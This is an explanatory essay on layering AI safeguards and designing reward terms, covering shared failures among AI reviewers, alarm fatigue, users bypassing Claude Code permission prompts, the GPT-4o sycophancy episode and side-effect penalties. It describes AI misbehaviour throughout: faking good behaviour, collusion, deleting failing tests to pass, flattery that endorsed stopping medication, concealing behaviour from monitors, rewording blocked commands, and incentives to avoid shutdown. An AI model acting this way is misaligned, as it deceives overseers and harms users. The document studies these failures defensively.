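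The same limit appears in more recent work on panels of AI judges. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random starting point, and the second added about a tenth of what an independent judge would have. Errors that a panel fails to catch can also end up in training data. In a small experiment, such errors weakened the trained model's preference for the better answer once they affected 20 per cent of the data, although any effect on its accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise.

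### The case for layers, and a table of shared weaknesses

Layers that sometimes fail together can still be better than a single safeguard. If two reviewers have half their misses in common, they let through about half as much harm as one reviewer would. AI developers call this layering *defence in depth*, and Dung and Mai cite OpenAI and Google DeepMind as using it. Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe, so developers need several, preferably with different weaknesses.

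To look for shared weaknesses, Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven AI safety techniques might fail under seven conditions. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. The others were debate between AI systems, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can supervise (iterated amplification), altering a model's internal representations, and "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act.

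| Condition | Techniques vulnerable, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3 |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | 4 |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | 6 |

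Of the 49 entries in the table, 27 mark a technique as vulnerable and three are unclear. The three techniques that fit current training are all vulnerable to the same five conditions, so stacking them may add less protection than it appears to. Debate and altering internal representations share only one weakness, the last in the table, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

These entries are judgements, and the paper calls its analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The table and text are sometimes inconsistent. For example, iterated amplification is listed in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but described in the text as possibly prone to both. An entry also shows only whether a condition would disable a technique, not whether the technique would deal with the condition. Altering internal representations is marked as safe from collusion because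 collusion isn't relevant to it, but that doesn't help if two AI systems are colluding. The claim that this technique and debate together prevent "almost all failure modes" is therefore too strong. The table is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed stack than as an estimate of β.

### Making the layers different

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a common-cause failure as a combination of a cause and a *coupling factor* that lets the cause reach several parts. Designers can list what their layers have in common even though they can't foresee every cause.

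Airbus guarded well against shared failures on the A320. Ashmore and colleagues describe two types of flight control computer, with different processors and manufacturers, running four separate programs between them. On one flight the air conditioning failed, and both computers of one type stopped working because they contained a batch of parts that couldn't withstand the heat. The other type took over. Airbus also didn't treat these differences as a reason to build any of the programs less carefully. This is a sensible rule for AI reviewers too, because independence is hard to measure in advance.

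On an earlier Boeing project that led to the 777, separate teams were supposed to write independent versions of the flight control software. They had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost. The 777 got most of its variety from different processors and compilers instead. Two AI reviewers working from the same written policy could have a similar problem, because any gap in the policy would affect both.

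*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards differ in what they observe, which models they use and what authority they have. For the company, this suggests spending the second reviewer's budget on a different kind of check instead of another model that reads the same command. One option is to run risky commands on a disposable copy of the system and check which files change. That could catch a harmful script with an innocent name, though not one that behaves differently on a copy. Another is to have the database block large deletions unless a person approves them, which works even if the reviewer wrongly approves the command.

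If the agent wipes a database, the company can restore it from backups even if the reviewer missed the harmful command. But if the agent's password also gives it access to the backups, one command could delete both.

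## Allowing for how people respond to a safeguard

The calculations so far assume that people will work as they did before the safeguard was added. In practice, they may leave the checking to someone else, stop heeding alarms, or take more risk because they feel protected. Sagan's list includes the first and last. The three responses differ considerably in how much they matter and how good the evidence for them is.

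### Two pilots who each relied on the other

On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying 26 people over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi aircraft. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling the same area, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft over Turkey were following the traffic. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing everyone aboard.

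*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how several safeguards failed to prevent this. The fighters could send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The lead pilot got a friendly answer for about a second, then nothing, and attributed this to a fault in the system. The pilots twice reported the unknown aircraft to the AWACS. Its crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots.

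The lead pilot then flew past for three or four seconds, identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman looked for two or three seconds from further away and could not identify them. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, report that the wingman answered "tally two". The lead took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that it meant only that there were two helicopters. The wingman did not challenge the lead's identification, and both fired.

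Much the same happened between the pilots and an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. The officer heard them discussing the helicopters but didn't intervene, and later testified to expecting them to state their intentions or ask for guidance before attacking. The pilots' orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to this officer, but they didn't. The accident investigators thought the pilots had reason to believe the officer was listening anyway.

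The pilots' reliance on each other was only part of the problem. According to Leveson and colleagues, they had trained on photographs, taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without the wing-mounted fuel tanks that made these two look like Hinds. The commander of the operation also suspected that the pilots hurried because two F-16s, from a rival group of pilots, were due 10 to 15 minutes later. Nobody can say whether a pilot flying alone would have looked longer. But the wingman told GAO that in hindsight they should have made another pass. They might well have made one if the wingman had answered "I can't tell".

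The harm from this kind of reliance depends on how good the new check is. Suppose an engineer catches 5 of the coding agent's 10 harmful actions a day, and stops looking once the reviewer is added. If the reviewer catches 9, that is still 4 more than before, although the two would have caught 9.5 on average if the engineer had kept looking and their misses were unrelated. A reviewer that caught only 4 would leave the company worse off than before.

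### Too many alarms

Intensive care monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure looks wrong. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

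Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 per cent were false. Even the episodes behind the true alarms seldom needed treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of these alarms were for real episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that would justify treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

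Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They describe a patient who died in another hospital after repeated low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators said alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, had contributed to the death. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35 per cent of their working hours reacting to alarms. Nurses in this position could plausibly start to ignore some. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue.

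The company's reviewer would produce an even worse mixture, because only 9 of the roughly 1,009 actions it stops each day, or 0.9 per cent, are harmful. If a person has to decide whether each stopped action may go ahead, three people working successive eight-hour shifts have 1,440 minutes a day, or about 1.4 minutes per alarm, without breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the company needs ten or eleven people instead of three. It would also need some spare capacity, because alarms can arrive together, as *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out about hospitals.

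If the three people read every alarm and judge it correctly, the company still prevents 9 harms a day. If their attention drops and they release half the alarms unread, it prevents 4.5, and the number of harmful actions that run rises from 1 a day to 5.5. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but the share of harmful actions stopped falls from 90 per cent to 45. The average harm now has to be 222 times as bad as a false stop to justify the reviewer, instead of 111 times.

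This drop happens only because the tired staff release actions they haven't read. If unread actions stayed blocked, all 9 harmful ones would be stopped, along with about 500 harmless ones. Before the backlog builds up, the company should decide whether to release unread actions or keep them blocked.

### Taking more risk because of a safeguard

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman writes that people drive faster once cars have seat belts, but cites no study. This is an example of what Sagan calls overcompensation and researchers usually call *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He concluded that drivers' behaviour had cancelled out almost all the benefit of the safety devices that American law required.

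*Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) reports more direct evidence from a Munich taxi fleet. Drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully than drivers of similar taxis without them, and had about as many accidents.

Seat belts, however, don't seem to make drivers reckless. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and road deaths across the United States. If belts made drivers reckless, more people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, should have died as belt use rose. They found no significant sign of this. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but careless driving didn't seem to be the reason.

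The difference may arise because drivers feel the effect of better brakes every day, while a seat belt has no noticeable effect until a crash. An assessor should therefore worry more about a safeguard that makes risky work feel easier than about one that people don't notice during normal work.

If a safeguard prevents a fraction r of the harm, people have to create 1/(1 − r) times as much danger to bring the harm back to its old level. The reviewer catches 90 per cent, so they would have to create ten times as much, whereas 25 per cent more is enough to cancel the benefit of a safeguard that catches 20 per cent. Risk compensation is therefore unlikely to make the reviewer useless, as long as each harm stays about as serious as before. But if the company feels safe enough to give the agent access to its payment system, one missed action could do more harm than the reviewer prevents in total.

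### How well people supervise AI

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments gave people AI advice on a decision, which is a different task from watching an agent and stopping it when necessary.

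More recent evidence on that job comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. The figure had reached 97 per cent by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the requests. In the reviewer example, a perfect checker would approve 99.999 per cent of the agent's actions.

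In a more informative test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, during each session, replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

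The person would also have added little as a second layer. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, so they were even less likely than usual to notice the commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and arguing for a change it had already decided to make. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so people at work may be more careful. The comparison also counts only the dangerous commands that got through, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Even so, these objections can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

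If the company's staff recognised harmful actions at the testers' average rate, they would keep about 1.2 of the reviewer's 9 catches a day. At the 5 per cent rate they would keep fewer than 0.5, and at 1.4 minutes per alarm they would reach their fiftieth alarm after 71 minutes. They would probably do better, because a stop from the reviewer would warn them and the testers had no such warning. Even so, assuming a drop of half no longer looks pessimistic.

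People can still be useful supervisors when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is reasonable if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

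### Safeguards that people get round

Norman adds what he calls the *Dedicated Worker problem* to Sagan's list. When security gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat it. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. They are sure to benefit from finishing on time, while the accident the rule guards against will probably never happen. Norman doubts that training can solve this, because well-trained, well-motivated people do it too, including security professionals.

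Claude Code's users behave much as Norman would expect. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent had turned off permission requests, either entirely or for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

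A safeguard proposal should therefore include an estimate of how many people will bypass it. If a quarter of the coding agent's work ran outside the reviewer, and that work was as dangerous as the rest, the reviewer would catch 6.75 harms a day instead of 9. The loss would be larger if engineers mostly bypassed the reviewer for unusual commands, because those are the ones it is most likely to stop. Auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring users' broadest approval rules while it is on.

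### Fewer alarms, clear responsibility and planted tests

The obvious remedy for alarm fatigue is to sound fewer alarms, and a few sources often produce a large share of them. In the hospital study, one patient accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. This patient's heart signal was weak in six of the seven available readings but strong in the seventh, so a monitor that used all seven could have avoided many false alarms. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient's heart rate stayed just above the standard limit and nobody raised the limit. The company should likewise check whether a few routine jobs cause most of the reviewer's false stops.

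A safeguard that raises fewer alarms overall usually misses more real dangers. The quick first check in Anthropic's auto mode, used alone, blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic added a slower second check of whatever the first one flags, which cut false blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

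If a second check had the same proportional effect on the company's reviewer, false stops would fall from 1,000 to about 47 a day, and catches from 9 to about 8. Staff would have 26 minutes for each alarm instead of 1.4. Assuming they then judged all 8 correctly, the reviewer without the second check would prevent more harm only if staff recognised more than 89 per cent of the real dangers among its 1,009 alarms, and the evidence from the testers suggests they would recognise far fewer.

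Many blocked actions don't need a person to step in. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approvals, which also limits how often an agent can reword a forbidden command and try again.

When an alarm does reach people, one person should be responsible for each decision. Before the Black Hawks were shot down, the officer commanding the air operation also commanded two air wings. Afterwards, according to GAO, the military gave the job to a colonel with no other command and defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly. It also added the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. The last two changes made identification easier without adding another person to rely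 on.

A second checker should reach a judgement before hearing the first one's. The wingman already knew that the lead had reported Hinds, and could answer without naming any type of aircraft. The company could ask staff to write down what a stopped command would do before they are allowed to release it. Staff might follow this rule with 55 alarms a day, but with 1,009 they would soon find a way round it.

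The company also needs to measure whether staff are paying attention, because it may not learn of the harmful actions they release until much later. It can plant test cases, as Anthropic did, by changing only the text on the screen so that approving the command does nothing. Five a day would give 100 in 20 days. If staff refused 50 of them, the true refusal rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether half the reviewer's catches are being lost. The planted commands should closely resemble real ones, because staff who learn to recognise the tests will pass them without reading the other commands.

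## Adding a term to a reward

Adding a term to a reward always changes the model in training, because changing the model is all the term does, whereas people may or may not change how they work when they get a new safeguard.

Training raises the total score, so a deduction added to a reward deters a behaviour only if it exceeds what the behaviour gains from all the other terms together. Its effect therefore depends on the rest of the reward, unlike the relays on the AFTI/F-16, which opened above 35 volts whatever else the engineers fitted to the aircraft.

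Suppose the company retrains its coding agent with a deduction for deleting files that the user never mentioned. When a test fails, the agent can try to repair the code honestly, which succeeds half the time and gives an average reward of 0.5. It can also delete the failing test, which always leaves the remaining tests passing and gives a reward of 1. A deduction of 0.6 lowers the reward for deletion to 0.4, so honest repair scores higher. Then someone adds a bonus of 0.3 for finishing quickly, which deletion always receives and repair never does. Deletion now scores 0.7, so the same deduction no longer makes honest repair the better option.

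The weight was a poor compromise even before the speed bonus, because some deletions are useful. If removing an out-of-date cache file raises the agent's chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent, any deduction above 0.3 stops the agent from removing it. Deterring the harmful deletion takes a deduction of more than 0.5, so no single weight can deter that deletion and still allow the useful one. A deduction that applied only to test files would work better, though the agent could still edit a test so that it always passes.

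### How much a term really counts

Reward terms may improve together or trade off, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes, and their weights alone don't settle how strongly each one affects training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then gives each attempt a push equal to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

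A positive push makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. According to *GDPO* (2026), the common practice with several reward terms is to add them up and apply this formula to the total. The table shows two groups of four attempts, where passing the tests earns 1 point and deleting a file subtracts 0.1.

| Group | Rewards | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Two pass and two fail, and one of each deletes a file | 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
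| All four pass, and two delete a file | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the first group, deleting a file lowers an attempt's push by only 0.2, and training still makes the passing attempt that deleted a file more probable. In the second group, the same deduction lowers the push by 2. The deduction therefore has little effect while the model often fails, but a large effect once it nearly always passes. *SAW* (2026) reports a similar shift in a model learning to use tools, where the reward for correct answers soon stopped varying while the reward for correct formatting kept changing.

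Adding up the terms before applying the formula can also hide how many terms an attempt satisfied. In a group of two attempts, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same pushes as rewards of 0 and 2, although the 2 may mean that an attempt satisfied two terms instead of one. *GDPO* addresses this by applying the formula to each term separately and then adding the results.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) also adjusts for correlations between the terms. With four terms, for accuracy, format, length and structure, its method earned the most reward over the training run, 1.306 against 1.257 for GDPO and 1.116 for plain GRPO. But about two-thirds of its lead over GDPO came from format, length and structure. On questions kept out of training, its accuracy was about 0.49, compared with 0.52 for both simpler methods. Developers who looked only at the total reward would have picked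 the method that answered fewer questions correctly, though the accuracy figures come from only two training runs per method, so the ranking could change.

Penalties added as safeguards can also outweigh the reward for the task itself. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that learned to write social media posts, with penalties for echoing the source, repetition and lack of variety. Together the penalties exceeded the positive reward, and the model learned to echo text, which one of them was meant to prevent. Cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent fixed the problem. This is one small project, but developers can easily check for the same problem before training by adding up the penalties an ordinary good answer would incur and seeing whether its total reward is still positive.

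### The GPT-4o update

A much larger failure reached the public on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

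OpenAI completed the release on Friday the 25th. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of people's feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable to add because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback signal probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

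OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how individually harmless changes combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.08 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.04 ahead, and training starts to push the model towards it. Testing each change separately would miss this, so developers need to test the combination too.

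OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the trial users responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

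The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added those same ratings to the reward. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would tend to do well in the trial too, so the trial could miss a flaw in the reward. The expert testers judged the model differently, which is a reason to give their doubts more weight than their number alone would justify.

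### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to people's long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before release and let volunteers try models early. It also promised to block a release over a problem with the model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. That last promise deals most directly with what went wrong in April. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had given no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

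In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Its remedy for the effects of one added reward term therefore included adding another. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, added an evaluation for emotional reliance on the model, which the release process in May had not included.

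These large improvements show that an added term can work. It isn't clear from the card whether the scorer used in training also graded the tests. If it did, some of the improvement could come from answers that still flatter people in ways the scorer doesn't detect. More generally, rewarding a model when a monitor detects nothing can train it to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up, because both earn the same score.

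### A reward that spread beyond its setting

Developers sometimes apply a term in only one situation, hoping to limit its effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this failed with a reward for style. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, and OpenAI trained its models for one of them, Nerdy, with a separate reward. The reward happened to favour metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

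The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so the word was roughly 80 times as common in those responses as in others. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

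OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training its next model, GPT-5.5, before anyone found the cause, and GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to avoid mentioning them.

A strange word like "goblin" does little harm and is easy to count. The effects of a safety term could spread in the same way and be harder to notice. If the company penalised its agent for deleting files in customers' databases, the agent might also become reluctant to clear temporary files elsewhere, and users might only think it untidy.

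### Terms that leave the best policy alone

Developers often add small rewards for progress, because a model that gets no reward until it finishes a long task learns slowly. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that should ride a bicycle to a distant goal. If it also gets a reward for staying balanced, it may ride in circles for ever, especially if turning towards the goal risks a fall. A robot footballer with a reward for getting the ball may keep touching the ball instead of scoring.

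Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added term. They also proved that a term of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

never changes which policy is best, a policy being a rule for choosing what to do in each state. Here s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it. Φ, the *potential*, gives each state a number that the designer chooses. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait for it.

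Suppose a task has three states, A, B and a goal G. The agent starts at A and can step to B, and from B it can step to G or back to A. Reaching G gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to G has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because the reward comes on the second step. Circling between A and B forever has a return of 0.

Now add a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal. Finishing is worth

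1 + 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 4.6.

An agent that circles collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The best policy now never reaches the goal. A smaller bonus would be safe, but how small depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, circling is the better policy once the bonus exceeds about 0.80. At γ = 0.99, where later rewards count for more, a bonus of just over 0.06 is enough.

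Suppose the designer instead gives A, B and G potentials of 1, 2 and 0. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, the step back costs 1.1, and the step from B to G costs 2. Finishing is worth

0.8 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 1.7.

Each circle is worth 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, and circling forever is worth −0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = −1.

| Added term | Finishing | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0 |
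| Bonus of 1 per step towards the goal | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Potentials of 1, 2 and 0 | 1.7 | −1 |

The potentials lower both values by exactly 1, so finishing stays 2.7 ahead. The first step adds γΦ(B), the second subtracts the same amount, and so on, until only −Φ(A) remains. That term is the same for every path from A. The goal has a potential of 0 because no later step would cancel a nonzero one.

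### Why the guarantee seldom covers safety

A safety term usually has to change the best policy. Suppose the agent can also jump from A straight to G by wiping a customer's database on the way. This route is worth 3, compared with 2.7 for the safe route, because the reward comes one step sooner. The potentials lower these values to 2 and 1.7, so the harmful route still leads by 0.3. No other choice of potentials would help, because each path from A loses the same amount. A plain deduction of more than 0.3 for wiping the database does change the ranking, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

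*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to a reward that leaves the best policies the same. One such change is a penalty on something the best policy never does. That doesn't help much here, because a safety term is needed most when the harmful behaviour would otherwise score best.

The theorem also covers only the best policy, and real training often stops well short of it. Two potential-based terms can lead to different models after the same amount of training, and developers use such terms because they affect how quickly a model learns. An assessor can still use the theorem. If a proposed term is meant only to speed up learning, the designer should write it in the potential form or explain why not. If it is meant to change behaviour, someone has to check by other means that it changes only the intended behaviour.

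### Penalising side effects, one repair at a time

Between about 2018 and 2021, several researchers looked for a general safety term so that designers wouldn't have to list every kind of damage. This work is now mostly of historical interest, and much of it used small simulated grid worlds. It is still useful because the researchers recorded the new problems each fix caused.

The basic idea is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

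reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The *baseline* is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures how far the two differ, and β sets how much the difference counts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested different choices of d and of the baseline.

Some earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead used *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and averages the results. Pushing a box into a corner then receives a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because the agent can never get the box out of the corner.

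Choosing the baseline was harder. With the obvious baseline, the state the world was in when the agent started, relative reachability also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person ate it, every state in which the sushi still existed would be out of reach. Those losses would count against the agent, so it took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

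The next baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent had no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent's task was to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break. Rescuing it counted as a departure from the baseline, and the agent would be penalized for that at every later step. So the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break, a behavior called *offsetting*.

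The next fix was a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. The table shows relative reachability's score with each baseline, from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
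|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | good | near 1 |
| Doing nothing from the start | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Skipping the latest action | near 1 | good | near 1 |

*(The vase results are for the version that also penalises delays in reaching a state.)*

In two of the three worlds, an agent with no penalty behaved well, and a penalty with the wrong baseline made it behave badly. A designer who tested only the box world would have seen every version succeed. Another test gave the agent a chance to disable its off switch. With the do-nothing baseline, penalties that counted only losses of ability led the agent to disable the switch. Penalties that also counted gains did not, but they can discourage useful changes.

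### What the stepwise baseline missed

The stepwise baseline overlooks delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after the next step, and by the time it lands, its breaking is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the agent did nothing more, starting from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compared the two futures.

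This still wasn't enough. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is already the expected outcome, so it has no incentive to close the door. Here the agent should undo its earlier action, unlike in the conveyor belt example.

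The 2020 paper also tried a different term, which rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This brought back interference, because an agent might take food away from someone in case a later task needed it. The fix was to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing from the start, which meant using a do-nothing baseline again. In worlds without chance events, the corrected reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline. Offsetting then became a problem again. One proposal was to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stayed done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

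*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished its task has a reason to avoid being shut down. The paper concludes that offsetting remained unsolved. It also questions whether doing nothing is a safe comparison, because a car whose driver does nothing will probably crash. Where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, an impact penalty may stop the agent from acting at all, and a penalty weak enough to let it act may also allow real damage.

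The penalties did prevent the damage in the box world, and the stepwise version passed all three tests in the table. Krakovna and colleagues called avoiding these failures a bare minimum. But each test covered a failure that somebody had already thought of, so passing them gave little assurance about failures nobody had anticipated.

Later researchers have moved some of this work out of training. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a related penalty when an agent chooses an action and adjust the penalty's weight as losses occur. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished agents, not through training.

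### Questions to ask of a proposed term

1. Does the term need to change which behaviour scores best, or only help the model learn it sooner? If it only needs to speed up learning, the potential form rules out rewards for circling.
2. Can the model collect the term repeatedly without finishing? Designers can compare the value of the most profitable loop with the value of finishing, as in the example with A, B and G.
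3. How much does the unwanted behaviour earn from all the other terms together? A deduction has to exceed that gain, and any new bonus calls for a new calculation.
4. What useful behaviour does the term discourage? If no weight separates the useful cases from the harmful ones, the designer needs a more specific signal.
5. Will attempts at the same task differ on this term? Under GRPO, if every attempt in a group deletes a file, the deduction lowers the average by the same amount and has no effect.
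6. If the term penalises change, what does it compare the world with? The designer should work out what the agent would gain by preventing other people's actions, undoing its own work or avoiding shutdown.
7. Which existing signal restrains the behaviour that would do most harm, and does the new term work against it? The test for that behaviour should not rely on the same ratings or scorer as the new term.
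8. Does the behaviour appear where the term doesn't apply? OpenAI found the spread of goblins by comparing answers with and without the Nerdy prompt.
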